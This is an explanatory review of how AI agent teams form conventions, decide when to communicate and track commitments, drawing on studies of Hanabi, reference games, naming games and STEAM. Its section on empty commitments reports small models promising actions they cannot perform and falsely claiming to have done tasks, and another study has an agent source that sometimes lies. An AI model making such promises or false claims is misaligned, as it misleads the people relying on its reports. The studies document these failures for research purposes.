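A helper that has worked with one lead agent for months might report "97" to mean that 97 per cent of the records have been copied. Another company's agent might take it to mean that 97 files are left. Plain language, such as "97 per cent of records copied", takes longer to write, but it doesn't depend on which shorthand the reader has learned.

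### From levers to cards

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited supply of hints about colour or number and try to play the cards in order. The maximum score is 25. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

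Swapping the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, so other-play could stop agents from giving one colour a private meaning. Other-play raised agents' score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether a card was playable raised the score to 17.65 without other-play, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents. With the best other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With a strong self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. That self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training. So even an agent that coordinates well with agents it hasn't trained with may do badly with people.

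Other-play can also leave arbitrary choices in place. Some Hanabi agents learned to use a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works if the colours are relabelled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proved that other-play can fail when several incompatible policies do equally well. Suppose two players each pull one of two identical levers, twice, and happen to match the first time. They can then both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule works if both players follow it, and relabelling the levers doesn't turn one rule into the other.

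Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a fixed way to break such ties, and proved that the result is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had set it. They saw this as a reason to change the problem, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary tie-break have already coordinated in advance, which the problem was supposed to rule out. They suggest letting designers share only the general idea of a training method, without its code, settings or random seeds.

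Avoiding arbitrary conventions also has a drawback. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) measured how much more often players of a hint-based card game succeed than they would without conventions. Human players gained more from conventions than any of the trained agents. On conventions that both groups used, people had no advantage over agents at the second of the five levels tested. Most of the human players' extra gain came from hints that pointed to a card other than the ones they touched, which none of the agents learned to use.

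### Learning the task and learning the partner

An agent can also learn a new partner's conventions, and it will do so faster if it can tell them apart from what the task requires. In the database move, the task requires checking the copy before the switch-over, and any competent replacement for Helper A would know to do it. But the replacement has to learn from the team that "hold" means everyone stops, because that is a convention.

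Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built this distinction into an agent. Its neural network has one part for the task, which it uses with every partner, and a separate part for each partner i. They combine as

π_i(a | s) ∝ g(a | s) × p_i(a | z)

where π_i is the probability of action a in situation s, g is the task part's estimate, p_i is the partner part's, and z is information about the situation that the task part passes on. Training pushes g towards the average of the best replies to all the partners. Where only one action works, every partner takes it and g puts nearly all its weight there. Where two actions work equally well and partners differ, g divides its weight between them and leaves the choice to the partner part.

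For example, suppose that half of all partners choose option 2 and half choose option 4. Then g gives each option 0.5. If the partner part for a new partner learns to give 0.9 to option 2 and 0.1 to option 4, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, and the agent picks option 2 nine times in ten, without having to relearn that the other options are worthless. In tests on a simple choice game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi, agents trained this way generally adapted to new partners better than agents without the separation.

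Shih and colleagues also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. In their experiment, 23 pairs of people chose among four options without talking, and saw each other's choice after each try. Some situations had one good option, while others had two and the partners had to settle on one of them. After five tries, the pairs moved to a new task. On their first try at it, they coordinated much better when the same two good options came back than when the two good options were a new combination.

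The agent in this work always knew which partner it was dealing with, which a real newcomer might not. The model also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choice in the next, but someone who calls one disk "the archive disk" will probably name the others by their use too. A partner may also know several conventions and switch between them. *ConventionPlay* (2026) allows for this by defining a convention as a set of strategies that work with one another, and by letting the sets overlap. For example, an agent that can use both English and French belongs to both sets.

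### People with people, models with models

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models form conventions in a reference game as people do. They compared pairs made up of two people, one person and GPT-5, or two copies of GPT-5. Each pair saw the same ten tangrams over 50 turns, in five blocks that each used every figure once. The partners took turns as director and matcher. The director wrote one description, the matcher chose a figure, and both then learned whether the choice was right. The matcher could not ask questions. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the 109 human participants, plus directions for formatting its answers.

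Jones and colleagues measured whether partners kept to the same words by comparing successive descriptions of a figure. They divided the number of words that appeared in both descriptions by the total number of distinct words across the two.

| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, rising to 93% | 20, falling to 6 | 0.23, rising to 0.43 |
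| Person and GPT-5 | 54%, rising to about 70% | about 30 by the end | 0.23, rising to 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56%, rising to 99% | 58, falling to 56 | highest throughout, about twice the human pairs' by the end |

The copies of GPT-5 did not understand each other well at first, but they got 86 per cent right by the second block and almost everything right by the fourth. Their descriptions became stable but hardly any shorter. A long message takes a model no extra effort, and the model can look up earlier descriptions word for word in the conversation.

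Mixed pairs improved only a little. People mostly described the figures by analogy, as in "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to describe triangles and angles. In the human pairs, 68 per cent of descriptions were purely analogical, compared with 5 per cent in the GPT-5 pairs. People often proposed a short name that GPT-5 then did not adopt. Directors kept more of a description if it had worked the last time, except when GPT-5 was directing a person. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people.

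The second experiment tested whether these differences were only a matter of style. Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They compared 39 pairs with this "humanlike" prompt, 39 with the original prompt and 32 pairs of people. The new prompt shortened the messages in mixed pairs to human length and produced a similar mix of analogy and geometry. It also made GPT-5 keep more of the descriptions that had worked. Accuracy rose slightly, but both accuracy and the share of repeated words remained well below those of human pairs.

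People rated the humanlike model as more helpful and adaptable than the model with the original prompt, but less so than a human partner. Of its partners, 59 per cent thought it was human, compared with 12 per cent for the original and 84 per cent for people. An agent can therefore sound like a good partner without learning the team's names for things.

Two copies of GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt did form short, stable and accurate names. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair, and that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see. The copies share their training and prompt, so a phrase that suggests a figure to one will tend to suggest it to the other. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers had also tuned the humanlike prompt in games between copies of GPT-5, which may have favoured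 those pairs. The prompt's instruction to shorten messages as the game went on may also have led the model to drop words that a human matcher still needed.

### Twelve baskets

Zeng and colleagues obtained a different result for pairs of models. Over four rounds, directors described 12 baskets to matchers who had 16 to choose from. The partners kept their roles throughout and could exchange as many messages as they liked. The study covered 89 pairs and used GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off.

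Human pairs improved from 80 per cent correct to over 90. Two copies of GPT-5.2 started at about 92 per cent and fell to 77. When the model directed a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a round. Pairs in which a person directed the model started with the lowest accuracy and did not improve. AI matchers typically repeated an AI director's whole description back, and sometimes chose the wrong basket even after the two had cleared up a question about it. Some people who tried to ask an AI director for clarification seemed to give up.

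The two studies agree that mixed pairs did poorly, both with and without free conversation. They disagree about pairs of models, which may be partly because they used different settings. GPT-5.2's directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, a failure to keep track of the task rather than to agree on names. When Zeng and colleagues switched reasoning on, pairs of models scored between 83 and 100 per cent in every round, with no steady decline. They take the lack of steady improvement as a sign that the models built no common ground, but scores that high leave little room to improve. They ran these tests at most twice per setting, so the results are only suggestive. Jones and colleagues used low reasoning effort, alternating roles and a smaller set of figures.

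Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with other companies' models. With Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50 per cent by the fourth round, whichever model directed. With Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy ended at 8 per cent when GPT-5.2 directed and at about 63 per cent when Claude directed. These figures also come from one or two runs each. They fit the idea that similar partners have an advantage, and suggest that a database team shouldn't count on helpers that run on different models to settle on names by themselves.

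### Training models to shorten their language

Two studies from 2025 tried to teach models this behaviour. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used a program to find places in 2,000 television scripts where a character mentioned something again in fewer words. They turned these into pairs of better and worse continuations. The short version was labelled better for a repeated mention, and the long version for a first mention, since the listener wouldn't yet understand the short one. They also taught the models to put a special marker before each repeated mention.

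The models played a word game in which they described one of four everyday items, such as a dustpan, without naming it, and GPT-4o-mini guessed the item. Each item came up six times. Standard models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not become more efficient, and often wrote longer messages as the game went on. After training, a small Gemma model cut its messages by 26 per cent, from 42 characters to 31, and a small Llama model cut its messages by 14 per cent. With both, GPT-4o-mini's guesses became more accurate over time. Human speakers got down to 17 characters, excluding about a third of participants, who kept changing their descriptions and had probably misread the instructions.

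In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model through reference games with a listener model, without examples of human conversations that grow shorter. The speaker wrote four descriptions of each target and learned from comparisons that ranked the shortest description the listener understood above any that was longer or led to a wrong guess. With human listeners and sets of four photographs, the trained model's messages became 41 per cent shorter over a game, while its success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, messages shrank by 29 per cent and success rose by 27 per cent. By the fourth repetition, people also responded 52 per cent faster for photographs and 35 per cent faster for tangrams.

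The model needed to be rewarded for both success and brevity. Messages grew 7 per cent longer when Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, and a simulated listener did little better than chance when they rewarded only brevity.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jones and colleagues, who found conventions between untrained copies of GPT-5 but no real conventions between GPT-5 and people. The studies differ about untrained models largely because they define conventions differently. Hua and colleagues expect a convention to make messages shorter, and the copies of GPT-5 barely shortened theirs until they were prompted to. The studies do disagree about prompting, which Hua and colleagues found did not work well. However, Hua and colleagues used older models, and Jones and colleagues had refined their prompt over many trial games.

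The success with human listeners is harder to dismiss, because it shows that a person and a model can arrive at short names together. But the model always gave the descriptions, so the experiment didn't test whether it would adopt names that a person proposed. The games also used four pictures rather than ten. Before the tangram games, Vaduguru and colleagues had trained the model's image-processing component on people's descriptions of tangrams, because the model could not otherwise describe the figures distinctly. That supports Jones and colleagues' view that partners need a similar way of seeing things. General-purpose models may lack this similarity by default, but training can apparently supply some of it.

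### Naming games in populations of models

A convention can also spread through a group whose members interact only in pairs. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a *naming game*. In each step, two agents are picked at random from a population of 24, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its last five interactions and isn't told that it belongs to a group.

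Populations of four models each settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so by round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the game with other models and compared them with a standard mathematical version. In that version, each agent keeps a list of names (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, 2025). If the speaker says a name on the hearer's list, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the hearer adds it. Simulated agents following these rules needed a median of 2,076 interactions to agree. The language models that reached agreement were 2 to 28 times faster.

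The populations chose some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. Ashery and colleagues examined this bias in a game with only the letters Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history showed no clear preference, choosing M 50.8 per cent of the time. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always took its partner's. These responses favour neither letter, because two mismatched agents swap letters.

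The bias appeared at the third interaction. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent with M and Q swapped in its history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Later partners then met M more often, and the group settled on it. Testing one agent by itself would not have revealed this preference.

Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. They started with a population whose agents all used the same letter and added *committed* agents that always used the other one. Each mismatch with a committed agent gave an ordinary agent a reason to change, and once there were enough committed agents, the whole population switched. In experiments with people, this critical mass had been about 25 per cent. For the models it ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model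 and on which letter the group had started with. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter even with no committed agents. In the 2026 rerun, six committed agents out of 24 overturned a convention within 162 interactions.

One stubborn helper might therefore change how an agent team talks. If Helper B always wrote "done" for "copied but not checked", the others might start to do the same. But the naming game makes such a change easy, because its agents remember only a few turns, both names are equally good, and nobody can object. In the database team, the person can write down at the start what "done" means.

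A group of models may also settle on a name without learning much from one another. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses work by Flint and colleagues, who simulated very large populations using choice probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain size, every population that agreed settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. The paper argues that such a regularity isn't a genuine norm, because a group starting from the same conditions would always have ended up with the same word. It also fits poorly with Lewis's definition of a convention, which requires an alternative that the members would have followed if the others had. A person who joins such a group can't assume that the agents would take up a different word as readily as people would.

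## What must a team member tell the others, and when?

Under the theory of joint commitment, a partner must tell the others when the goal is achieved or impossible, but reporting everything would overwhelm them. If Helper A reported every table it locked and every file it wrote, the lead agent would spend the night reading and might miss the one message about the full disk.

Pynadath and Tambe's *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002) contrasts two practical rules based on the theory. In a system that Nicholas Jennings built in 1995, agents announce that the joint goal has been achieved as soon as they believe it. In Milind Tambe's system, STEAM, they speak only if silence would probably harm the team more than sending the message would.

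### The cost of a message

Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, developed STEAM after simulated helicopter pilots failed repeatedly in military training exercises. Programmers had written separate coordination instructions for each situation they foresaw. In one run, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander flew home alone after a fight and left the others at the battle position. Tambe replaced these instructions with STEAM's general rules for teamwork, based mainly on joint intentions theory.

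Suppose an agent learns something that ends a joint activity, and the team gains B if it ends the activity in good order. A message costs Cc, so sending one yields B − Cc. If the agent stays silent, there is a probability τ that the fact is not common knowledge, in which case the team loses Cmt through poor coordination. Silence therefore yields B − τ × Cmt on average, and the agent should send the message if

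τ × Cmt > Cc

All the costs are costs to the team, not just to the sender.

At one in the morning, Helper A knows that the backup is incomplete. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that nobody else will notice, that the team would then lose 60 minutes, and that interrupting the lead agent costs 5 minutes. Silence costs 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes on average, so Helper A should report the failure. Other numbers give other answers:

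| Situation | Average loss from silence | Cost of message | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 min | 5 min | Yes |
| Another program checks every backup, so the chance falls to 0.05 | 3 min | 5 min | No |
| The team could repeat the backup quickly, so it would lose only 20 minutes | 4 min | 5 min | No |
| Only the person can help, and waking the person costs 15 minutes | 12 min | 15 min | No |
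| The person is asleep, but the team could lose 600 minutes restoring old data by hand | 120 min | 15 min | Yes |

With the original costs, the answer changes when the chance that nobody notices falls below 5/60, or about 8 per cent. But 0.2 is probably too low for τ, because τ also covers the case where the lead agent notices the short file and says nothing, so that the failure is still not common knowledge.

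When visibility was good, Tambe's pilots did not announce that they had reached a point on their route, because their teammates could see this and little depended on it. They did report enemy tanks, even though their teammates would probably have seen those too, because the consequences of missing them were serious.

STEAM also limits each message to the team or subteam that shares the activity, and has the sender include whatever information the next task requires. A pilot who spots tanks tells the other pilots to abandon the flight plan and gives the tanks' position so that they can fly around the tanks. Helper A's report should likewise include how much space the backup needs, so that the lead agent can choose another disk.

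An agent that has crashed can't report anything. STEAM deals with this by having the designer state how each role contributes to the joint activity. If a step requires both a scout and a group that waits for the scout's report, the group can infer from the scout's crash that the step has failed. It can then look for a replacement or go home. The lead agent in the database team would need a similar rule for a stalled Helper A.

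### When a failure is only likely

Suppose that at half past twelve the disk is filling up, and Helper A thinks there is an even chance that the backup will fail. If it announces a failure, the team may stop work for nothing. Tambe adds δ, the probability that the event really does end the activity, and Cn, the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The agent should now announce the failure if

δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn

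If a false alarm wastes 20 minutes, the left side is 0.5 × 0.2 × 60 = 6 and the right side is 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, so Helper A should not announce that the backup has failed. For such cases, STEAM has a weaker message that only warns of a threat to the activity. This warning has no false-alarm penalty but helps the team somewhat less. Sending a message takes 5 minutes, which is less than 6, so "the disk is filling up and the backup may stop" is worth sending if it helps nearly as much as a firm announcement would.

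Tambe compared a balanced team, which used these calculations, with a cautious team that always communicated and a reckless team that communicated only when the possible loss was high. With four pilots each, the balanced and cautious teams completed all six versions of an attack mission, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, the cautious team's simulation could no longer run in real time on the one computer each team had. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that the team needed.

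In a separate transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team. When Tambe then made the transport helicopters arrive late, only the balanced team coped. The reckless team's earlier success had therefore depended on nothing going wrong.

These experiments show that a team can leave out most of its messages and still do its job, but they are less informative about how to choose the numbers. STEAM used rough values of low, medium and high, and its designers supplied the costs. Its estimate of τ relied on the assumption that teammates in the same place see the same things, which is reasonable for helicopters flying together but not for software agents with access to different logs. If Helper A assumed that the others could see its backup log, it would set τ close to zero and say nothing.

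### A partner whose plan is partly hidden

Telling a partner something he doesn't know can be pointless, because it may not change what he does. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009), in *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who are making dinner. Alice is making the main course when she learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. Bob is making an appetizer, but she doesn't know which one. If she leaves to tell him about the allergy, she may ruin her own dish.

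Kamar and colleagues give Alice a *probabilistic recipe tree*, which extends the recipes of SharedPlans theory. Some nodes list the steps a recipe requires. Others list alternative recipes with the probability that Bob has chosen each one, such as 0.7 for mushroom puffs and 0.3 for salads. Alice calculates the expected value of the dinner given what Bob is probably making, then recalculates it with the recipes he would probably choose if he knew about the allergy. She tells him about the allergy if the gain outweighs the burden of communicating.

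She can use the same method to decide whether to buy an ingredient for Bob. To decide whether to ask him something, she works out how much each possible answer would improve her own plan and weights each improvement by how likely that answer is.

Suppose Helper B learns that a technician will disconnect the archive disk at one o'clock. Helper B thinks there is a 0.7 chance that Helper A is writing the backup there, in which case the disconnection would waste 60 minutes. If Helper A could easily use another disk, a warning would save 0.7 × 60 = 42 minutes on average and would be well worth a 5-minute interruption. If the chance were 0.05, the warning would save an average of 3 minutes, less than the interruption takes, so Helper B should keep quiet.

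Kamar and colleagues tested the method with simulated players who crossed a coloured board by giving up chips, where only one player could see the traps. Players who calculated the value of informing or asking did at least as well as players who always informed or never communicated, at every message cost tested. Informing worked best when the player who saw the traps had good information about the other's chips. Asking was useful when the traps changed often, but a player who wrongly expects change will keep asking needlessly.

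The players could also help by giving chips away. When the helper knew little about the other player's chips, giving chips away mostly brought no significant gain over never helping. An agent therefore needs a fairly good idea of its partner's plan to help efficiently, and the team has to provide that information in the shared plan or through earlier messages.

### Which interruptions do people accept?

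People don't always accept an interruption that would help the team. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009), in *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork*, studied this with a game in which a person and a computer agent each chased a moving goal on a board of 36 squares and shared a combined score. The agent could see its goal only at the start, but could interrupt the person once to ask for its current location. If the person agreed, both missed a turn. The person could see the whole board, so in principle they could work out whether answering would raise the score.

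Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2013) collected more than 700 of these games in *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*. When an interruption was clearly worthwhile or clearly harmful, people's decisions matched the calculation. When the gain or loss was small, they were more willing to accept if they thought the request came from a person, although it always came from a program. They also overestimated the benefit to themselves and underestimated the benefit to their partner, even though only the combined score counted. Kamar and colleagues could predict with almost 90 per cent accuracy whether someone would accept, by combining a general model with a model of that person's habits.

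An agent that follows Tambe's rule should take this into account. If the person has only an even chance of responding to a message about the backup, the average saving falls from 12 minutes to 6, which is barely more than the time lost by sending it. Interruptions can also do lasting harm. Kamar and colleagues point out that a navigation system that keeps interrupting may annoy drivers until they ignore it or turn it off. Their game allowed only one interruption, so they couldn't measure how quickly people lose patience.

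### When do people step in?

People also interrupt agents. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people each doing 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop or met a web page that was too complicated for it. They also stepped in to express preferences they had not mentioned at first. Someone who asked for toothpaste might name a brand only after watching the agent pick a different one.

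Some users almost never stepped in, some stepped in briefly and then handed control back, some went back and forth with the agent, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would step in, which happened at about 15 per cent of the steps in their test. A model that always predicted no intervention would be right about 85 per cent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, their best model scored 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.29 without special training and GPT-4o scored 0.20.

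Even such weak predictions seem to have pleased users. Guo and colleagues built a browser agent that asked for input only when it expected the user to step in, and its ratings from 16 people averaged 36.8 per cent higher than the original agent's. But 12 of the 16 had never used the original, so much of the comparison is between different people. The ratings also don't show whether the agent let more mistakes through. In the database move, the most worrying case is a person who never steps in, because their past behaviour gives no evidence about which failures are worth a message.

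Another approach is for an agent to speak when it is unsure who is doing what. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, tested this in a cooking game in which new orders kept arriving. Their agent assigns a probability P to each possible division of the work and speaks when

−Σ P ln P ≥ ε ln N

Here N is the number of possible divisions and ε is a threshold between 0 and 1. The left side measures uncertainty, which is greatest when all divisions are equally likely. With two possibilities and a threshold of 0.6, the agent would speak if it gave each a probability of 0.5. It would stay silent if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, because the uncertainty would be 47 per cent of the maximum.

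When the agents could see the whole kitchen, talking made little difference, since they could infer one another's jobs by watching. When they could see only part of it, the agents that talked finished an average of 18 time steps sooner than agents using the same method without messages. The experiment had only six runs per condition. It also put no penalty on sending messages, so it doesn't show when talking would still be worthwhile if there were one.

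This trigger would help the database team if each helper thought the other was checking the copy. It would not make Helper A report the short backup, because Helper A isn't unsure about anything. Groholski and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger may not reflect what a partner already knows.

### Facts that only one member holds

In a *hidden profile* task, the facts everyone in a group knows point to the wrong choice, while the facts that would correct it are scattered among individual members. The database team is in this position before the switch-over. Everyone can see that the copy is complete and the tests have passed, but only Helper A knows that there is no usable backup.

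Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports such a test with groups of four agents running on the same model. The agents discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. Each model played 400 rounds. The better option won a majority about 85 per cent of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time in groups of the other models. Four members voting at random would have scored 31 per cent, if a tie doesn't count as a majority. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the groups failed because of how they shared and used the facts, not because the decisions were too hard.

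Groups of people fail in similar ways. Their discussions tend to return to what everyone already knows, and members either don't mention what only they know or don't insist on it once the others have agreed among themselves. Tambe's rule could help members mention private facts if they knew which of their facts were private. It doesn't help when a member mentions a fact but doesn't insist on it, because the rule treats a fact as known once someone has sent the message. If Helper A reports the short backup once and the other three carry on discussing the switch-over time, the message has had no effect.

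Making agents trust one another more would be an unsafe remedy. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. More trust would help an agent when a lone colleague is right, but would also make it more likely to be misled by one who is lying. In the backup example, the lead agent can check the size of the file instead of deciding whether to trust its colleague.

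*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents do when they have to pool facts by talking. In one task, two agents had to choose a menu when each knew only some of the ingredients and the guests' tastes. Other groups divided jobs among three agents. The table gives scores as a percentage of the best possible result and covers only tests in which agents had no calculation tools.

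| Model and task | Agents that pool facts | One agent with all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, menu from numbers | 96 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1, menu with tastes described in words | 56 | 91 |
| GPT-5.1, dividing up jobs | 80 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, menu from numbers | 12 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, dividing up jobs | 50 | 41 |

GPT-5.1 lost almost nothing when the facts were numbers, but a lot when some were descriptions that overlapped or left things out. Four in ten of its menus in that task broke a constraint, such as using ingredients that weren't available, and so scored zero. The last row shows that discussion can also help, which Wang and colleagues attribute to agents having a chance to notice mistakes. The researchers switched off the models' internal reasoning, so the scores probably understate what the models could do with it on.

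### Promises and what becomes of them

Agents often say what they will do, and their partners plan around it. Philosophers and computer scientists first treated commitment as an agent's persistence in its own intentions, as in the theory of joint persistent goals. Later work, much of it by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, treats it as a relation between two parties. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version in which a debtor owes a creditor some action within a set time once a condition holds, unless something releases the debtor.

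Such a commitment goes through stages. Suppose Helper A promises the lead agent a full backup by two o'clock, once the tables are locked.

| Stage | What happens | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Made | The debtor gives the promise | Helper A sends the message |
| In force | The condition comes true | Helper A locks the tables |
| Fulfilled | The debtor does what it promised in time | A complete file exists by two o'clock |
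| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws the promise | At one o'clock, Helper A writes that it can't finish |
| Released | The creditor no longer requires the action | The lead agent writes that it has another backup |
| Violated | The time runs out without the action | At two o'clock the file is still short |

Anyone with the messages and the file can work out which stage the promise has reached without deciding what a language model believes or intends. The life cycle also distinguishes cancelling a promise from violating it. There is no backup in either case, but if Helper A cancels at one o'clock, the team has an hour to find more space. A designer has to decide whether the debtor may cancel alone. Under Margaret Gilbert's account of joint commitment it may not, but a rule that held Helper A to an impossible backup would be of little use unless it also required Helper A to warn the team.

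### Promises with nothing behind them

Some promises are impossible to keep from the moment they are made. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow." Tang and colleagues call this an *empty commitment*. It occurs when the agent has no tool for the action, won't be running at the right time, or promises something on behalf of someone it can't assign work to. Unlike a broken promise, an empty commitment can be detected immediately from the agent's message and set-up.

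Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests, such as "Tell me when the CI run on my PR finishes", to four small models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. (A CI run automatically tests a software change.) When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they failed in 45.9 per cent of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2 per cent and falsely claimed to have already done something in 8.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4 per cent of replies. Its rate was lower mostly because it said what it couldn't do.

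With a scheduling tool, the small models failed 14.8 per cent of the time. Some of those failures were promises the models could have kept. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the models didn't call the tool for 7.6 per cent of the promises that depended on it.

The exact failure rates are uncertain. The automatic checker tended to count honest refusals and clarifying questions as empty promises, and correcting for this could lower the 45.9 per cent rate to 31.5. More than half of the requests were written for the study, and on real commands to voice assistants the failure rate without tools was 26.2 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the replies, including its own.

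Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of requests the scheduler could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can remember | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to use the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

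Rewriting the reply worked best, but it only makes the reply honest. If the model has failed to set a reminder, the user learns that there isn't one and still has to set one. None of the remedies reliably made the models use their tools.

An empty promise is particularly harmful in a team that treats silence as a sign that all is well. At ten in the evening, Helper A might tell the person, "I'll let you know if the backup stops." If Helper A runs only when someone sends it a message, it can't keep that promise, and the person may go to bed reassured. The designer therefore shares the duty to notify, and has to provide something that wakes Helper A, or sends the warning in its place, when the backup stops.

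### Commitments that a program can check

*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has agents write their promises in a form that a program can check and carry out. The researchers tested pairs of agents in the building game Minecraft, where each agent knew something the other needed. For example, one knew that a customer had ordered a crafting table, and the other knew which agent had to make it.

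An agent's proposal lists its own steps and the steps it wants its partner to take. If the two agents' steps fit together, the program records a commitment with two obligations. The sender must deliver something, such as wooden planks, to its partner. The receiver must produce the finished result, but only once the program has verified the delivery. If the delivery never arrives, the sender is at fault.

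These proposals were much shorter than ordinary conversation. Pairs running on a small trained model completed all 128 test tasks with either method, but the median time to reach a commitment was 2.3 seconds with proposals and 7.1 seconds with dialogue. Pairs running on a larger DeepSeek model completed all 768 trials with proposals and 766 with dialogue, which required 2.8 times as much generated text. Committing to several steps at once raised success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 91.3 to 98.1 per cent and reduced the number of decisions by about a third.

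The program checks separately whether the agents did what they promised and whether they completed the original task. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave agents the wrong information about who should make the product. The agents fulfilled all 403 commitments they formed, but never completed the task as assigned in 480 trials. In another experiment, agents had to work out the assignment from written descriptions. Of 2,198 failures after a commitment had formed, 2,181 occurred because the agents faithfully carried out the wrong assignment.

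Helper A could fail in the same way. If the lead agent had mistakenly asked for a backup of the test database, Helper A could deliver a complete file on time and the team would still be unable to restore its customer records. Checking whether Helper A kept its promise would not reveal the mistake, so someone would also have to compare the file with what the move requires.

The method has so far worked with two agents, reliable messages and a world that doesn't change while the agents act. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much work it takes to revise a long commitment after something changes, as the database team would have to do when the disk fills up.

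## How do agents in a team talk to each other, and how well do they coordinate?

In Zhu and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, a program could check the agents' promises because the agents wrote them in a fixed form. Agents used such forms long before they ran on language models. In the 1990s, researchers designed *agent communication languages*, in which every message names the kind of act it performs, such as informing, requesting or proposing. Today's agents mostly write to one another in ordinary language, and they also leave work for one another in shared files and databases.

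### Messages that name their act

Bădică and colleagues explain that agent communication languages grew out of speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed. According to this theory, people do things by speaking. For example, someone who says "The window is open" may intend to inform a listener, ask them to close it or warn them about the cold. A human listener works out the intention from the context, but in an agent communication language the sender has to state it.

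The two best-known languages were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and its more formal successor, FIPA ACL, named after the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. FIPA (2002) standardised a library of 22 acts. Helper A could use one of them to report the stopped backup:

```
(inform
  :sender           helper-a
  :receiver         lead-agent
  :content          "((not (complete customer-backup)))"
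  :language         fipa-sl
  :ontology         database-move
  :conversation-id  backup-1)
```

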